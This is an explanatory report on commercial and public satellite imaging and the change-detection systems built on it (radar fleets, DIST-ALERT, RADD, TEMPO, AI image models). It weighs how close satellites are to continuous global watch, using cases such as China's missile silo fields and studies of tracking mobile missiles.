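| Capella (US) | 25–50 cm, 5 × 5 km | About 1 m, 5 × 20 km | Hours to a day, if ordered |
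| Umbra (US) | 25 cm, about 5 × 5 km | 1 m, about 10 × 10 km | Hours to a day, if ordered |
| Synspective (Japan) | 1 m or finer, about 10 km wide | 3 m, 20–30 km wide | About a day, if ordered |
| Sentinel-1 (EU, public) | 5 m, 80 km wide | 5 × 20 m, 250 km wide | 6 days for a pair on the same track |

ICEYE has by far the largest of the four commercial fleets, with more than 60 satellites launched by the end of 2025. The other three companies each had roughly ten or fewer in service. All four work mainly by tasking, so their revisit intervals show how often they can image a place a customer has chosen. Sentinel-1 monitors broad areas, mostly in a mode that covers strips 250 kilometres wide, and anyone can download its images for free. It passes at around six in the morning and six in the evening, when the Doves are not overhead. NISAR, a US and Indian satellite launched in July 2025, also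 covers nearly all land every 12 days, in strips about 240 kilometres wide.

Radar largely fills the gaps that cloud and darkness leave in coverage of a chosen site. The Congressional Budget Office modelled several constellations of large military radar satellites and found that even five satellites could produce a picture with 1-metre resolution within about 45 minutes of a request, on average. With 21, the average fell below 7 minutes. The proposed satellites were far more powerful than today's commercial ones, but the commercial fleets have more satellites. An analyst who suspects there is a new building under the cloud at Nusantara could probably get a sharp radar picture within a day.

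Interpreting that picture may require an older one for comparison. A radar picture taken from the east shows different walls and slopes from one taken from the west, so software that detects changes works best with images from the same track. Sentinel-1 and NISAR build up a series of such images for nearly all land, but the commercial fleets have one only for places where a customer has paid for regular images.

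### Could radar cover all land every day?

Radar works at night, so a satellite can use both halves of its orbit and cross the equator about 30 times a day. About 1,340 of ICEYE's 30-kilometre strips would fit around the equator, so some 45 satellites could cover it daily with 3-metre detail. ICEYE has launched more than that, but power limits how long each satellite can transmit. Land makes up 29 per cent of the Earth's surface, so each radar would have to transmit for about 28 minutes per orbit on average. The large satellites analysed by the Congressional Budget Office had batteries for 30 minutes of each 105-minute orbit, and a system of nine would have cost at least $35 billion over 20 years. A small commercial satellite can typically transmit for only a few minutes per orbit. At five minutes per orbit, imaging all land daily would take about 250 satellites, none of which would be available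 for customers' orders.

Daily radar coverage of all land at sharper resolutions is much further off. At a resolution of 25 centimetres, covering all land takes about 6 million scenes of 5 by 5 kilometres. If each scene takes five seconds and each satellite can transmit for five minutes per orbit, imaging them all in a day would take more than 6,000 satellites. No company or government has a radar fleet that delivers daily images of all land even at 3 metres.

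About six coarse radar satellites, each imaging a strip as wide as Sentinel-1's, could in principle cover all land once a day, or about 11 if each day's picture had to come from the same side. For now, the public satellites return to the same track every 6 to 12 days. In Sentinel-1's usual mode, the smallest distinct patch of ground measures 5 by 20 metres. A cleared hectare covers about 100 such patches, which is enough for existing programs that send out alerts of forest loss through the clouds. The hut covers less than a third of a patch. Unless it has metal walls and stands on open ground, it would probably stay hidden until the sky cleared or someone ordered a sharper radar picture of that spot.

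## Finding new activity in the images

Even a clear picture of a new building is useful only once a person or program notices the building. In 2020 and 2021, Planet's satellites photographed the construction of a Chinese missile field for more than a year before anyone outside government reported it.

### Silos in the desert

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with Jeffrey Lewis at the Middlebury Institute in California, used Planet's pictures to find 119 missile silo sites under construction near Yumen, in the desert of north-west China. The Washington Post reported the discovery on 30 June. Older pictures showed that work had begun around March 2020, about 15 months before the discovery.

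The site was easy to see. The silos stood about 3 kilometres apart in a grid covering roughly 1,000 square kilometres. Builders hid each excavation under a dome-shaped shelter dozens of metres across, large enough to fill a hundred or more pixels in a Dove's picture. The desert sky is usually clear, and at their typical rate of about 290 images a year, the Doves would have photographed each silo site some 360 times before the public learned of it.

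Analysts found the next fields much faster. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists spotted one near Hami, about 380 kilometres to the north-west, and the Federation reported it on 26 July, just under five months after work began there around March 2021. In August, researchers at the US Air Force's Air University described another field, in Inner Mongolia, where work had begun that spring. The satellites had hardly changed since 2020, but analysts now knew to look for a regular grid of domes on empty, flat ground.

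These delays are in public discovery. Governments with their own satellites had probably noticed earlier, since US Strategic Command commented that the public was finding what the command had been warning about all along. Still, the company with the daily pictures and the many analysts who could buy them missed a construction site the size of a large city for over a year. To notice such a site within days, a program has to check every place, including those where nobody suspects anything.

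### How a program detects change

The simplest method is to subtract yesterday's picture from today's and flag every pixel that differs. This flags almost everything, because the pictures rarely line up exactly, the light changes and plants grow. Most of the work in change detection is removing these differences.

The University of Maryland and OPERA, a NASA project, developed DIST-ALERT, for example, to detect vegetation loss across nearly all land. NASA first puts images from the Landsat 8 and 9 and Sentinel-2 satellites on a shared grid of 30-metre pixels and adjusts them so that the same field has nearly the same colours in each. This loses Sentinel-2's 10-metre detail but gives the system a new image of each place every two to four days, according to *OPERA Level-3 Disturbance Alert* (Pickens, Hansen and Song, 2024).

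The program then estimates how much of each pixel plants cover and compares the estimate with a baseline for the same season. The baseline is the lowest cover in pictures taken within 15 days of the same calendar date in the previous three years. If a patch of grassland has a baseline of 62 per cent for early June and has 10 per cent cover this June, the program records a loss of 52 percentage points. A savanna that people burn every June sets off no alert when it burns again, because its baseline is already low. But a camp built on the burnt ground might also go unnoticed until the grass around it grew back.

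Radar needs a different baseline. The RADD ("radar for detecting deforestation") alert system searches for forest loss in pictures from the Sentinel-1 radar satellites. It used two years of pictures to establish the normal range of echoes from each 10-metre pixel of forest (Reiche, Mullissa and colleagues, 2021, *Forest disturbance alerts for the Congo Basin using Sentinel-1*). It also adjusts each new picture so that the forest's typical brightness matches that of past pictures, because a dry season changes the echoes from all the trees at once.

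### What confirmation costs in days

A single odd picture may show only a cloud shadow that the program failed to mask, so alert systems wait for more pictures before they treat a change as confirmed. DIST-ALERT calculates a confidence score:

confidence = average loss in percentage points × (number of detections)²

It confirms the change when the score reaches 400. If half the ground in a pixel loses its plants, two detections give a score of 200 and three give 450, so confirmation takes three. The table applies the formula to other losses, using a typical interval of 2.9 days between pictures.

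| Loss of plant cover | Detections needed | Days after first detection, every pass clear | Days if half the passes are clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 50 points | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 30 points | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| 20 points | 5 | 12 | 23 |

If half the passes are clear, the first detection comes on average about four days after the clearing. Confirming a 50-point loss takes another 12 days, and a sharp picture might take two more, for a total of about 18. An analyst who ordered the sharp picture right after the first detection would have it in about six days, but would also order many pictures of places where nothing had been cleared.

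RADD weighs each new picture by probability. It opens an alert when a single picture gives a probability above 75 per cent that a pixel is no longer forest. Bayes' rule then combines this with the probability *q* from the next picture:

new probability = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

If each image alone gives a probability of 80 per cent, two together give 94 per cent and three give 98.5 per cent, which is above the 97.5 per cent that RADD requires to confirm an alert. Sentinel-1 images most of the Congo Basin every 12 days, so the third image comes 24 days after the first. If the second image gives only 30 per cent, the combined probability falls to 63 per cent. RADD drops an alert that it cannot confirm within 90 days.

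The measured delays are similar to those in this example. Reiche and colleagues separated pixels in the middle of a clearing, where nearly all the trees had gone, from those at its edge. RADD confirmed 74 per cent of the middle pixels within 24 days of the first detection and 95 per cent within 48. For edge pixels, the figures were 53 and 83 per cent. More frequent pictures helped surprisingly little, possibly because wet soil or leftover trunks can make cleared land look like forest in several pictures in a row. RADD confirmed 62 per cent of all pixels within 24 days where the satellites passed every 12 days, and 66 per cent where they passed at least every six days.

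### The false alarm problem

The Earth has about 14.9 billion hectares of land. If a program checks every hectare once a day and wrongly reports one in a million unchanged hectares as changed, it will raise about 14,900 false alarms a day. At a rate of one in ten thousand, it will raise about 1.5 million.

A person who spent a minute on each alarm could check 480 in an eight-hour shift. Checking them all would take 31 people working every day at the lower false-alarm rate, and about 3,100 at the higher one. Checking with sharp pictures would be harder. Vantor can photograph about 35,000 squares of 10 by 10 kilometres a day at its best resolution, and the 14,900 scattered alarms at the lower rate would use up to 43 per cent of that capacity. At the higher rate, one in ten thousand, there would be an average of one false alarm in every such square on Earth, so the alarms would be almost no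 help in deciding where to point the camera.

Systems usually reduce false alarms in stages, and each stage also discards some real changes. The table starts with a program that detects 90 per cent of real changes and has a false alarm rate of one in ten thousand. The percentages are illustrative.

| Stage | False alarms that pass | Real changes that pass | False alarms left per day | Real changes still found |
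|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detection | – | – | 1,490,000 | 90% |
| Repeat on the next clear picture | 10% | 90% | 149,000 | 81% |
| Agreement from a second sensor | 10% | 80% | 14,900 | 65% |
| Check against maps and weather | 20% | 95% | 3,000 | 62% |
| AI review of a sharp picture | 10% | 95% | 300 | 58% |

False alarms fall by a factor of 5,000, but the system now misses more than four real changes in ten. It also takes much longer, because most stages have to wait for another picture.

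Most harmless changes are still visible at the next pass. A flooded field is usually still flooded, and a ploughed one is still bare. The table therefore assumes that requiring two detections still lets through a tenth of the false alarms. If errors in successive pictures were independent, the requirement would cut the rate from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million, leaving about 150 false alarms a day.

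A second sensor helps because it is prone to different errors. A cloud shadow that looks like a change in a camera image has no effect on radar, and wet soil that changes a radar echo may look ordinary in a camera image. Global Forest Watch's *Near-Real-Time Disturbance Alerts for All Vegetation Globally are Now Available on GFW* describes a plan to give the highest confidence to alerts that at least two systems raise for the same pixel. An operator could instead accept an alert from either sensor alone, which would find more of the real changes but also include the false alarms from both sensors.

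Maps and weather records can explain many alarms without another picture. In 2026 researchers in the Netherlands and Germany extended radar alerts to Europe, where frost and falling leaves can look like logging. They added temperature data and a map of forest types, which greatly reduced false alarms. PEER's *New warning system detects forest disturbances in Europe almost in real time* reports that more than 91 per cent of alerts were correct, but that the system missed 25 per cent of real disturbances. The average delay was 27 days, although new radar pictures arrive every three to six days. A later correction can date the event to within about a day, which helps researchers study when people cut trees but doesn't make the warning earlier.

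TEMPO, the global building map made from Planet's pictures, also uses maps to discard unlikely results. Glazer and colleagues delete every building detected on permanent or seasonal water, or above 5,100 metres, the height of the highest known permanently inhabited town. Both rules remove many errors, but they also mean TEMPO will never show a new base on a higher plateau or a settlement on land that floods each year.

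### Most alarms may be real

RADD's results allow a rough estimate of how often it raises false alarms. Between January 2019 and the start of July 2020, it mapped 4.07 million patches of forest loss in the Congo Basin, about 7,400 a day. Reiche and colleagues found that 2.4 per cent of confirmed detections were false. If the same share of patches was false, RADD raised about 180 false alarms a day across 186 million hectares of forest, or about one a day per million hectares.

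This is close to the lower of the two rates above, but RADD achieved it under favourable conditions. It checked only forest, it ignored patches smaller than 0.2 hectares, and the figure includes only alerts that had passed confirmation. Reiche and colleagues examined 12 false detections, and seven were in swamps and savannahs that the system's forest map had wrongly included. A program that also had to check farmland, riverbanks and deserts would probably do worse.

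Even a perfect change detector would give someone looking for an illegal mine or a hidden camp far too many places to check. RADD found about 7,200 real changes a day on little more than one per cent of the world's land, and nearly 80 per cent of the patches were smaller than half a hectare. If all land changed at the same rate, there would be nearly 600,000 real changes a day. Most would be farming and logging, which that person would want to skip.

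Users of DIST-ALERT have to do this sorting themselves. According to Global Forest Watch, an alert could mean that someone has cleared the land for farming or that drought has damaged a crop, and the loss could be temporary or permanent. The Land & Carbon Lab, a partner organisation, has been testing a program that distinguishes causes such as mining, urban development and fire.

### Three systems compared

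DIST-ALERT comes closest to detecting new activity anywhere within days. It covers all land except Antarctica and Greenland, and NASA was still producing it in 2026. Global Forest Watch updates its own version weekly, which adds an average delay of three or four days, and shows only plant cover losses of at least 30 per cent. In a pixel fully covered by plants, that is a loss of 270 square metres, the area of nine of the 5-by-6-metre huts discussed earlier. One hut would reduce the plant cover by at most about 3 percentage points. A cleared hectare fills about 11 pixels and should be easy to detect.

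The largest gap is bare ground. The *Product Description Document* (Bato, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a highway built over a desert, which the vegetation alerts would not show because there were no plants to lose. The missile fields near Yumen and Hami were on similar ground, so the alerts would have been little help there even if the system had existed in 2020.

DIST-ALERT also has a general layer that measures how much a pixel's colours differ from those in the same season of the past three years. This layer could flag a dome or a new road in the desert, but Bato and colleagues describe it only as a quick way to find outliers, and it doesn't classify what it finds.

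NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory chose 300 sites to check the alerts, according to its *DIST Product Suite*. Two hundred came from areas where the system had detected vegetation loss, 50 from areas with other changes and 50 from areas with none. This is a sensible way to find out whether alerts are usually right, but 50 unchanged sites are too few to measure a false alarm rate of one in a million.

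OPERA planned to release a radar version in March 2026. Under the published requirement, it must detect a loss of at least half the vegetation's structure with 80 per cent accuracy in at least 80 per cent of the products checked, and OPERA allows 16 hours for processing. *OPERA DIST S1 Product Quick Guide* (Bato, Handwerger and Oliver Cabrera, 2025) lists construction and land development among the radar version's uses. Radar could therefore fill part of the desert gap as well as the gaps that cloud causes.

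RADD can find smaller changes, but only in humid tropical forest. Wageningen University's *RADD Forest Disturbance Alert* gives the current minimum size as 0.1 hectares, half the minimum in the Congo study. The first picture to show a clearing usually comes within 6 to 12 days, a large improvement on cameras in the Congo Basin, one of the cloudiest regions on Earth. In 2019 RADD mapped about four times as much forest loss in the Basin as an older alert system that used Landsat pictures, and about 40 times as much in Equatorial Guinea. Part of the difference is that the older system was designed to be more cautious.

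RADD's headline accuracy figures are uncertain. Reiche and colleagues estimate that it found 95 per cent of clearings of at least 0.2 hectares, but with a standard error of nearly 26 percentage points. They checked 500 detections and counted 488 as correct, including 24 edge pixels that they could not judge clearly and 46 clearings from before 2019 that an older map had missed. They had so few clear pictures to check against that they could often date a clearing only to within three or six months.

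RADD also publishes unconfirmed alerts. In four sample areas, it later confirmed about 62 per cent of them, again with a wide margin of error. An analyst who acted on them would gain several weeks but waste perhaps a third of the sharp pictures ordered. An analyst who waits for confirmation can also miss the activity altogether. Reiche and colleagues show a logging site in the Central African Republic where gaps in the trees closed within one or two months.

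TEMPO is much slower, but it maps buildings directly, so its results need less interpretation. It makes a map from each of Planet's three-month mosaics and combines the latest four maps by a vote. It keeps a building in a square about 38 metres wide if at least three of the maps show one there, and removes it if at least three show none. If the vote is tied, TEMPO keeps the building only if the ground was clear enough.

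Suppose a family builds a house in an empty valley in February. The January-to-March mosaic may show it, but the three older maps outvote it. In the next quarter the vote is tied, and if the view is clear, the house appears on the map for April to June. Glazer and colleagues say voting can add up to a quarter of delay, on top of the three months each mosaic covers. A house that first appears in June's pictures might be missing from that quarter's mosaic, because Planet chooses pictures for their overall appearance.

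Glazer and colleagues tested TEMPO on 59 sites where people had outlined the buildings by hand. Without the voting and the deletion rules, 27 per cent of the squares it marked as built contained no building, and it missed 8 per cent of the squares that did contain one. With them, false detections fell to 14 per cent, but misses doubled to 16 per cent.

TEMPO also rewards maps in which buildings appear and stay. It treats a large rise followed by a large fall as a likely error, which is reasonable for most towns. But a camp that stood for three months would look like such an error, and the vote would normally erase it.

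The table summarises the systems. "Correct" means the share of alerts or mapped squares that were right.

| System | Area | Smallest change | Typical delay | Correct | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIST-ALERT | Nearly all land with plants | About 270 m² of lost plants in a green pixel | Days for a first detection, 1 to 3 weeks to confirm | – | – |
| RADD | Humid tropical forest | 0.1 hectares | 6 to 12 days, then usually 2 to 7 weeks to confirm | 98% | 5% |
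| European radar alerts | European forest | Small groups of trees | 27 days on average | 91% | 25% |
| TEMPO | All land, with exceptions | Some single buildings | 3 to 6 months or more | 86% | 16% |

The RADD accuracy figures are for confirmed clearings of at least 0.2 hectares in the Congo Basin. None of these systems uses the Doves' daily pictures as they arrive. The public alerts that arrive within days use pixels of 10 to 30 metres, while the global building map based on Planet's sharper pictures takes months. A program that compared the Doves' daily pictures could in principle detect a cleared hectare in a day or two under a clear sky, but it would have to handle about a hundred times as many pixels as DIST-ALERT for the same ground, and the Doves' less consistent colours and positions.

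### AI models that read satellite images

Older programs have to learn each kind of object from labelled examples. Burke and colleagues argued in 2020 that perhaps the largest constraint on such programs had become a shortage of reliable labels rather than of images. Millions of houses have been labelled, but before 2021 programs had very few pictures of Chinese silo domes to learn from.

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, reduce this problem. An analyst can describe a target in words, or give the model two pictures and ask what has changed. But most of these models were trained mainly on ordinary photographs. According to *Agentic AI in Remote Sensing* (Alipour Talemi, Boone and Afghah, 2026), general models often do worse on satellite images because the sensors, viewing angles and meaning of what appears in the picture are different.

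Tests published in 2025 support this for the models of the time. GEOBench-VLM tested models with multiple-choice questions about satellite and aerial images, including how scenes had changed. The best model answered about 42 per cent correctly, roughly twice what guessing would give. TEOChat, a smaller model that Stanford researchers trained on series of satellite images, beat the much larger GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on several tasks involving change. The general models in both tests dated from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in December 2026.

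Developers have also combined language models with specialised programs. Change-Agent, one of the systems in the survey by Alipour Talemi and colleagues, uses a change-detection program to outline new roads and buildings in a pair of pictures. A language model then interprets the result and answers questions. RS-Agent has 18 tools, including one that finds objects in radar images. In STA-CoT, a system for geological mapping, one AI agent checks the others' conclusions.

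Such systems seem well suited to reviewing alarms. At one cent per alarm, an AI could review 14,900 a day for $149, or 1.5 million for about $15,000. It could compare each alarm with older pictures, crop calendars and planning records, which would take a person much longer than a minute. But to tell a tent from a patch of pale soil, it would still need sharper pictures, which are in much shorter supply than AI.

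High benchmark scores can also mislead, because the tests usually contain many images with changes, while almost every hectare on Earth stays the same from one day to the next. A model that correctly judged 99 per cent of unchanged hectares would still raise about 149 million false alarms a day. Such a model would be much more useful for reviewing a short list from another program than for searching the whole planet.

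Searching takes less computation with image embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to summarise patches of ground, so that similar places have similar lists. To compare two lists, a program multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. If each list is first scaled so that comparing it with itself gives 1, a total near 1 means that the two places are much alike. A program can compare a place with itself a year earlier to find change, or compare a known silo site with everywhere else to find similar sites. Some models, such as RemoteCLIP, turn both text and pictures into lists that can be compared with each other, so an analyst can search with a phrase instead of an example image.

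In July 2025 Google DeepMind released AlphaEarth Foundations, which summarises each 10-metre square of land as 64 numbers for every year since 2017. It combines optical, radar and other data. In Google's tests, its error rate was on average 24 per cent lower than those of the other methods. At one byte per number, a year of data for all the world's land takes up about 95 terabytes, which a large computing centre can search quickly.

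With such a tool, Eveleth could have used one silo site to search all of China's deserts for others, instead of searching by eye. It would have been less help in finding the first site soon after March 2020. Each of the published embeddings summarises a whole year, so a program comparing 2019 with 2020 could not have flagged Yumen until early 2021, though that was still several months before Eveleth found it.

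## How far the fleets are from continuous watch

An analyst who overlooks a missile silo in one picture can find it in the next, but a missile on a truck may be gone before the next satellite arrives. Coverage is persistent when the gaps between looks are too short for anything of interest to begin and end, or move out of reach. How short the gaps must be depends on the target. A new building will still be there in a month, so gaps of a week or two do little harm. Detecting a camp that people leave after two weeks requires a clear picture every few days. Tracking a moving truck requires one every few minutes, or every few seconds in traffic.

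### How a search area grows

Suppose a satellite photographs a truck, and the next picture comes after a gap of time *t*. If the truck can drive in any direction at speed *v*, it could be anywhere in a circle:

search area = π(*vt*)²

Something moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in a 15-minute gap, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Doubling the speed or the gap makes the area four times as large. The last column below shows how many 5-by-5-kilometre scenes, the size Planet sells from its sharper satellites, would cover the circle.

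| Gap | Radius at 40 km/h | Search area | Scenes needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.7 km | 1.4 km² | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 13 |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,000 km² | 200 |
| 8 hours | 320 km | 322,000 km² | 13,000 |

A person walking at 5 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in about 5 square kilometres after 15 minutes. Roads narrow the search for a truck. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) gives an average of 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre of China in the early 2000s, so a search area of 314 square kilometres would contain only about 53 kilometres of road. The length of road to search still grows with the square of the gap between images.

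The analyst also has to tell the truck from others like it. If there are *ρ* similar trucks per square kilometre, the circle will on average contain one of them after a time of

*t* = 1 / (*v*√(π*ρ*))

Where there is one similar truck per 100 square kilometres, a picture taken more than about eight and a half minutes after the last one may well show the wrong truck. The limit falls to 51 seconds with one similar truck per square kilometre, and to about 5 seconds with a hundred per square kilometre, as in a busy city.

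The Congressional Budget Office reached similar figures for military targets in its 2007 study of space radar, using information from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Large units are easier to follow because they turn slowly and contain many vehicles.

| Target | Time it takes to manoeuvre | Interval needed between looks |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 4 hours | 30 minutes |
| Division | 1.5 hours | 10 minutes |
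| Battalion | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Company | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Single missile launcher | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |

### The view from geostationary orbit

A camera in geostationary orbit would have no gaps between looks, but seeing fine detail from there takes an enormous mirror. Light spreads out slightly as it enters a telescope, which limits the finest detail the telescope can separate:

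finest detail = 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror width

A satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,800 kilometres up, would need a mirror about 24 metres wide to separate points 1 metre apart in green light (wavelength 550 billionths of a metre). From 500 kilometres up, a 34-centimetre mirror is enough. The James Webb Space Telescope's main mirror, the largest in space, is 6.5 metres wide, and a mirror of that size in geostationary orbit could at best separate points about 3.7 metres apart.

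Even with a 24-metre mirror, one satellite could not watch everything below it. A camera with a billion pixels, each covering a square metre, records 1,000 square kilometres at a time, about the area of a large city. The satellite could watch that city continuously in clear daylight, but it would have to turn away to look at anything else.

Radar has a similar problem with distance. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the area a radar can search for moving targets in a given time falls with the square of its distance from them. By that rule, a radar in geostationary orbit would need about 1,300 times the power or antenna area of one at 1,000 kilometres.

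### Keeping every place within reach

The alternative is to put so many satellites in low orbit that one is always near enough to photograph any given place. *The Benefits of Very Low Earth Orbit for Earth Observation Missions*, published in 2020, sets out the geometry. For a satellite at height *h* that can tilt its camera by an angle *ψ*, and an Earth of radius *R*, the ground within reach is a circle. Its radius, measured as an angle *θ* at the Earth's centre, and its area are:

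*θ* = arcsin[((*R* + *h*) ÷ *R*) × sin *ψ*] − *ψ*

area = 2π*R*²(1 − cos *θ*)

Dividing the Earth's surface by this area gives the smallest possible number of satellites, 2 ÷ (1 − cos *θ*).

| Height | Tilt | Reach to each side | Satellites, before overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 30° | 290 km | 1,900 |
| 500 km | 45° | 520 km | 600 |
| 1,000 km | 30° | 590 km | 460 |
| 1,000 km | 45° | 1,100 km | 135 |

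Raising the satellites reduces the number needed, but each pixel from the same camera covers ground twice as wide at 1,000 kilometres as at 500. Tilting farther also reduces the number but makes the images less sharp.

Because circles laid side by side leave gaps, even the most efficient arrangement needs about 21 per cent more satellites, or 2,300 and 720 at a height of 500 kilometres. A real fleet would need still more, because satellites in different orbits move relative to one another and can't hold that arrangement. Leaving out the oceans wouldn't reduce the number much, since every satellite in low orbit spends most of its time over water.

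Continuous coverage takes far fewer satellites for communication than for imaging, because a radio link can work when the satellite is low in the sky. *On the LEO Satellite Constellation Design for North Atlantic Coverage* (2026) calculates that fewer than 50 satellites could in theory cover an area equal to the Earth's surface if users' antennas could point almost to the horizon. The number rises rapidly once the satellite has to be more than 30 degrees above the horizon. An imaging satellite at 500 kilometres that tilts its camera no more than 30 degrees from vertical has to be at least 57 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the place it is photographing.

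Launching a couple of thousand satellites is possible, since SpaceX's Starlink internet network already had 7,061 working satellites, according to *Near-realtime Earth Observation Via Starlink LEO Satellite Constellation* (2025). In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) put the cost of one of Planet's half-metre SkySats at under $5 million, so 2,300 of them would cost less than $11.5 billion. Launching these 110-kilogram satellites would add about $400 million, using Fetter and Sankaran's figure of $1,500 per kilogram for a large modern rocket. The owner would have to replace the satellites every few years.

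However, this fleet would only keep every place within reach of a satellite. From 500 kilometres up, a satellite that can tilt 30 degrees could point anywhere within an area of 268,000 square kilometres, but a scene of 5 by 5 kilometres covers about one ten-thousandth of that. Any one spot stays within reach for at most about 80 seconds. A satellite that took a scene every five seconds could record 16 in that time, covering 400 square kilometres. The fleet could watch some chosen places almost continuously in daylight, but at any moment it would record almost nothing of the rest.

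Photographing all land every 15 minutes would take many more satellites. A WorldView Legion, which images a strip 10 kilometres wide, could cover at most about 63,000 square kilometres in that time. Dividing the Earth's surface by that area gives about 8,000 Legions, imaging constantly and without overlap. About half the land is in daylight at any moment, so with half-metre pixels the pictures would take up about 38,000 terabytes a day before compression.

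Cloud and darkness would still interrupt the watch. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an optical satellite can observe a place on land only about 30 per cent of the time, on average. They also checked the weather over two US submarine bases and two bomber bases for every hour of 2021. All four were in daylight with less than 25 per cent cloud at once in only 64 of the 8,760 hours.

### What the companies plan

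Companies use the word "persistent" much more loosely. Vantor (2026) announced two new kinds of satellite on 9 April and promised a "real-time view of the world". The following are the company's forecasts:

- **Pulse** satellites will have pixels in the 40-centimetre class and are meant for frequent looks at the same places. The first could be working as soon as 2027.
- **Vantage** satellites will have pixels in the 20-centimetre class, and the first two could follow as soon as 2029. At that size, a 5-by-6-metre hut covers 750 pixels and a standing person about four.

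Vantor expects the enlarged fleet to photograph the same place as often as every 15 minutes, but it's unclear how many satellites that involves. Via Satellite's *Vantor Introduces New Satellite Classes for High Resolution Imaging, Frequent Revisits* mentions "more than 10" Pulse satellites. Defense One's *‘Hybrid constellations’ are making it hard for militaries to hide* mentions two dozen high-revisit satellites and says the fleet will be complete some time after 2029.

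The 15-minute figure seems achievable at favourable latitudes. Suppose Vantor adds 24 Pulse satellites to its present ten and all 34 fly at about 500 kilometres. If they can point up to 30 degrees away from straight down, an average place on Earth would come within reach about once an hour. At up to 45 degrees, it would come within reach about every 34 minutes. If all the satellites also flew in orbits inclined 45 degrees to the equator, a place at 40 degrees north would come within reach about every 16 minutes. Places near the equator would wait longer, and places in the far north would get no passes.

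Pulse would therefore help most with places that customers already watch. Vantor says its monitoring software can detect changes at "hundreds of locations simultaneously", which is a tiny part of the Earth's land. Vantor also wants to use Pulse to decide where to point the sharper Vantage satellites. But Pulse, like other tasked satellites, will miss activity in places where nobody points it.

Planet's earlier forecasts show how much such plans can slip. In April 2022, the company planned 32 Pelican satellites that would take pictures with pixels as small as 30 centimetres, and it expected to start launching them in 2023 (Via Satellite, 2022). More than four years later, only ten were in orbit, and the pictures on sale still had 50-centimetre pixels.

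Production may now speed up. Planet opened a factory in Berlin on 22 September to build Pelicans in the 30-centimetre class (Planet, 2026). It expects to finish the first one before the end of the year and says the factory could eventually build up to 60 a year. However, Planet says the sharper Pelicans will image a strip 6 kilometres wide instead of 8. At that width, photographing all land once a day would take about 440 satellites, which the factory would need more than seven years to build at its maximum output.

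According to Aviation Week, Planet wants to speed up the introduction of Owl, its broad-area monitoring fleet. Owl could do more to reveal activity that nobody expects. How much more depends on its pixel size and how often it passes. If its pixels were half as wide as the Doves', about 13 would cover the hut instead of 3, and afternoon passes would catch activity that the Doves' morning pictures miss.

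The US military is working on satellites that detect movement instead of taking still pictures. In 2025, the Space Force planned to launch its first satellites for tracking moving targets on the ground within about a year, according to Albon's *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission*. It has since created its first unit for tracking moving targets from space, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*.

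### Is sensing ending concealment?

The best-studied test of continuous watch is the hunt for mobile nuclear missiles. A country that puts missiles on trucks relies on its enemies not knowing where the trucks are. If satellites could follow every truck, an enemy might believe it could destroy them all in a surprise attack.

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, published in *International Security*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors are eroding this protection. The US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Since then, the United States has gained better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and equipment for intercepting signals. The paper calls this "a revolution in remote sensing". Lieber and Press accept that finding mobile forces remains a major challenge, and their argument depends on combining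 many kinds of sensor, not on satellites alone.

Existing fleets fall far short of literal "constant almost real-time global surveillance", which an article in The Cipher Brief says optical and radar satellites can provide when combined with AI and automated targeting.

Studies of tracking by radar satellites have reached much more cautious conclusions. A radar can detect a moving vehicle because movement towards or away from the radar slightly changes the frequency of the echo. But relative to a satellite, the ground is moving at about 24,000 kilometres an hour, so a truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour is hard to distinguish from the ground around it.

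The Congressional Budget Office modelled fleets of 5, 9 and 21 radar satellites with 40-square-metre antennas. Under its cautious assumption about signal processing, they could detect a vehicle moving at 18 kilometres an hour in North Korea only 1 to 7 per cent of the time. Even under the most favourable assumptions, 21 satellites could observe a vehicle moving at 36 kilometres an hour only 40 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on latitude. They would lose it among similar vehicles during the gaps, and on average the radars could follow a vehicle for 1 to 4 minutes.

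The simulation assumed that vehicles move at random, so a program that used road maps and features of the vehicle's radar echo would probably do better. Radars have also improved. Fetter and Sankaran note that Canada's RADARSAT-2, with a 20-square-metre antenna, has detected passenger cars moving as slowly as 8 kilometres an hour. But detecting a car during one pass is much easier than following it for hours.

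The Office also considered a simpler task, finding a launcher just after it had fired. Infrared satellites would see the launch and give the approximate position, and the radar satellites would have 3 to 4 minutes to find the launcher before the crew packed up and left. A fleet would need 35 to 50 radar satellites to reach North Korea in time on 95 per cent of occasions. Even the 21-satellite fleet would have cost $66 billion to $94 billion over 20 years, in 2007 dollars.

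Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, examined what the missile crews could do to avoid detection. The study modelled a Chinese DF-31 missile on an 18-metre truck moving at 20 kilometres an hour, and a planned US fleet of 21 radar satellites. Li found three weaknesses:

- **Buildings and trees block the view.** If a truck drives 3 metres from a row of three-storey buildings, the radar can see it only when the satellite is more than 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar also can't detect moving targets almost directly below it, which leaves less than a one-in-four chance of seeing the truck. Trees lining both sides of the road would hide it almost completely.
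- **Turns hide movement.** When the truck moves at right angles to the radar's line of sight, its echo looks like that of a stationary object. This can last for 36 to 100 seconds, during which the truck travels 200 to 560 metres. If it turns at a busy junction, the radar may then pick up the wrong vehicle.
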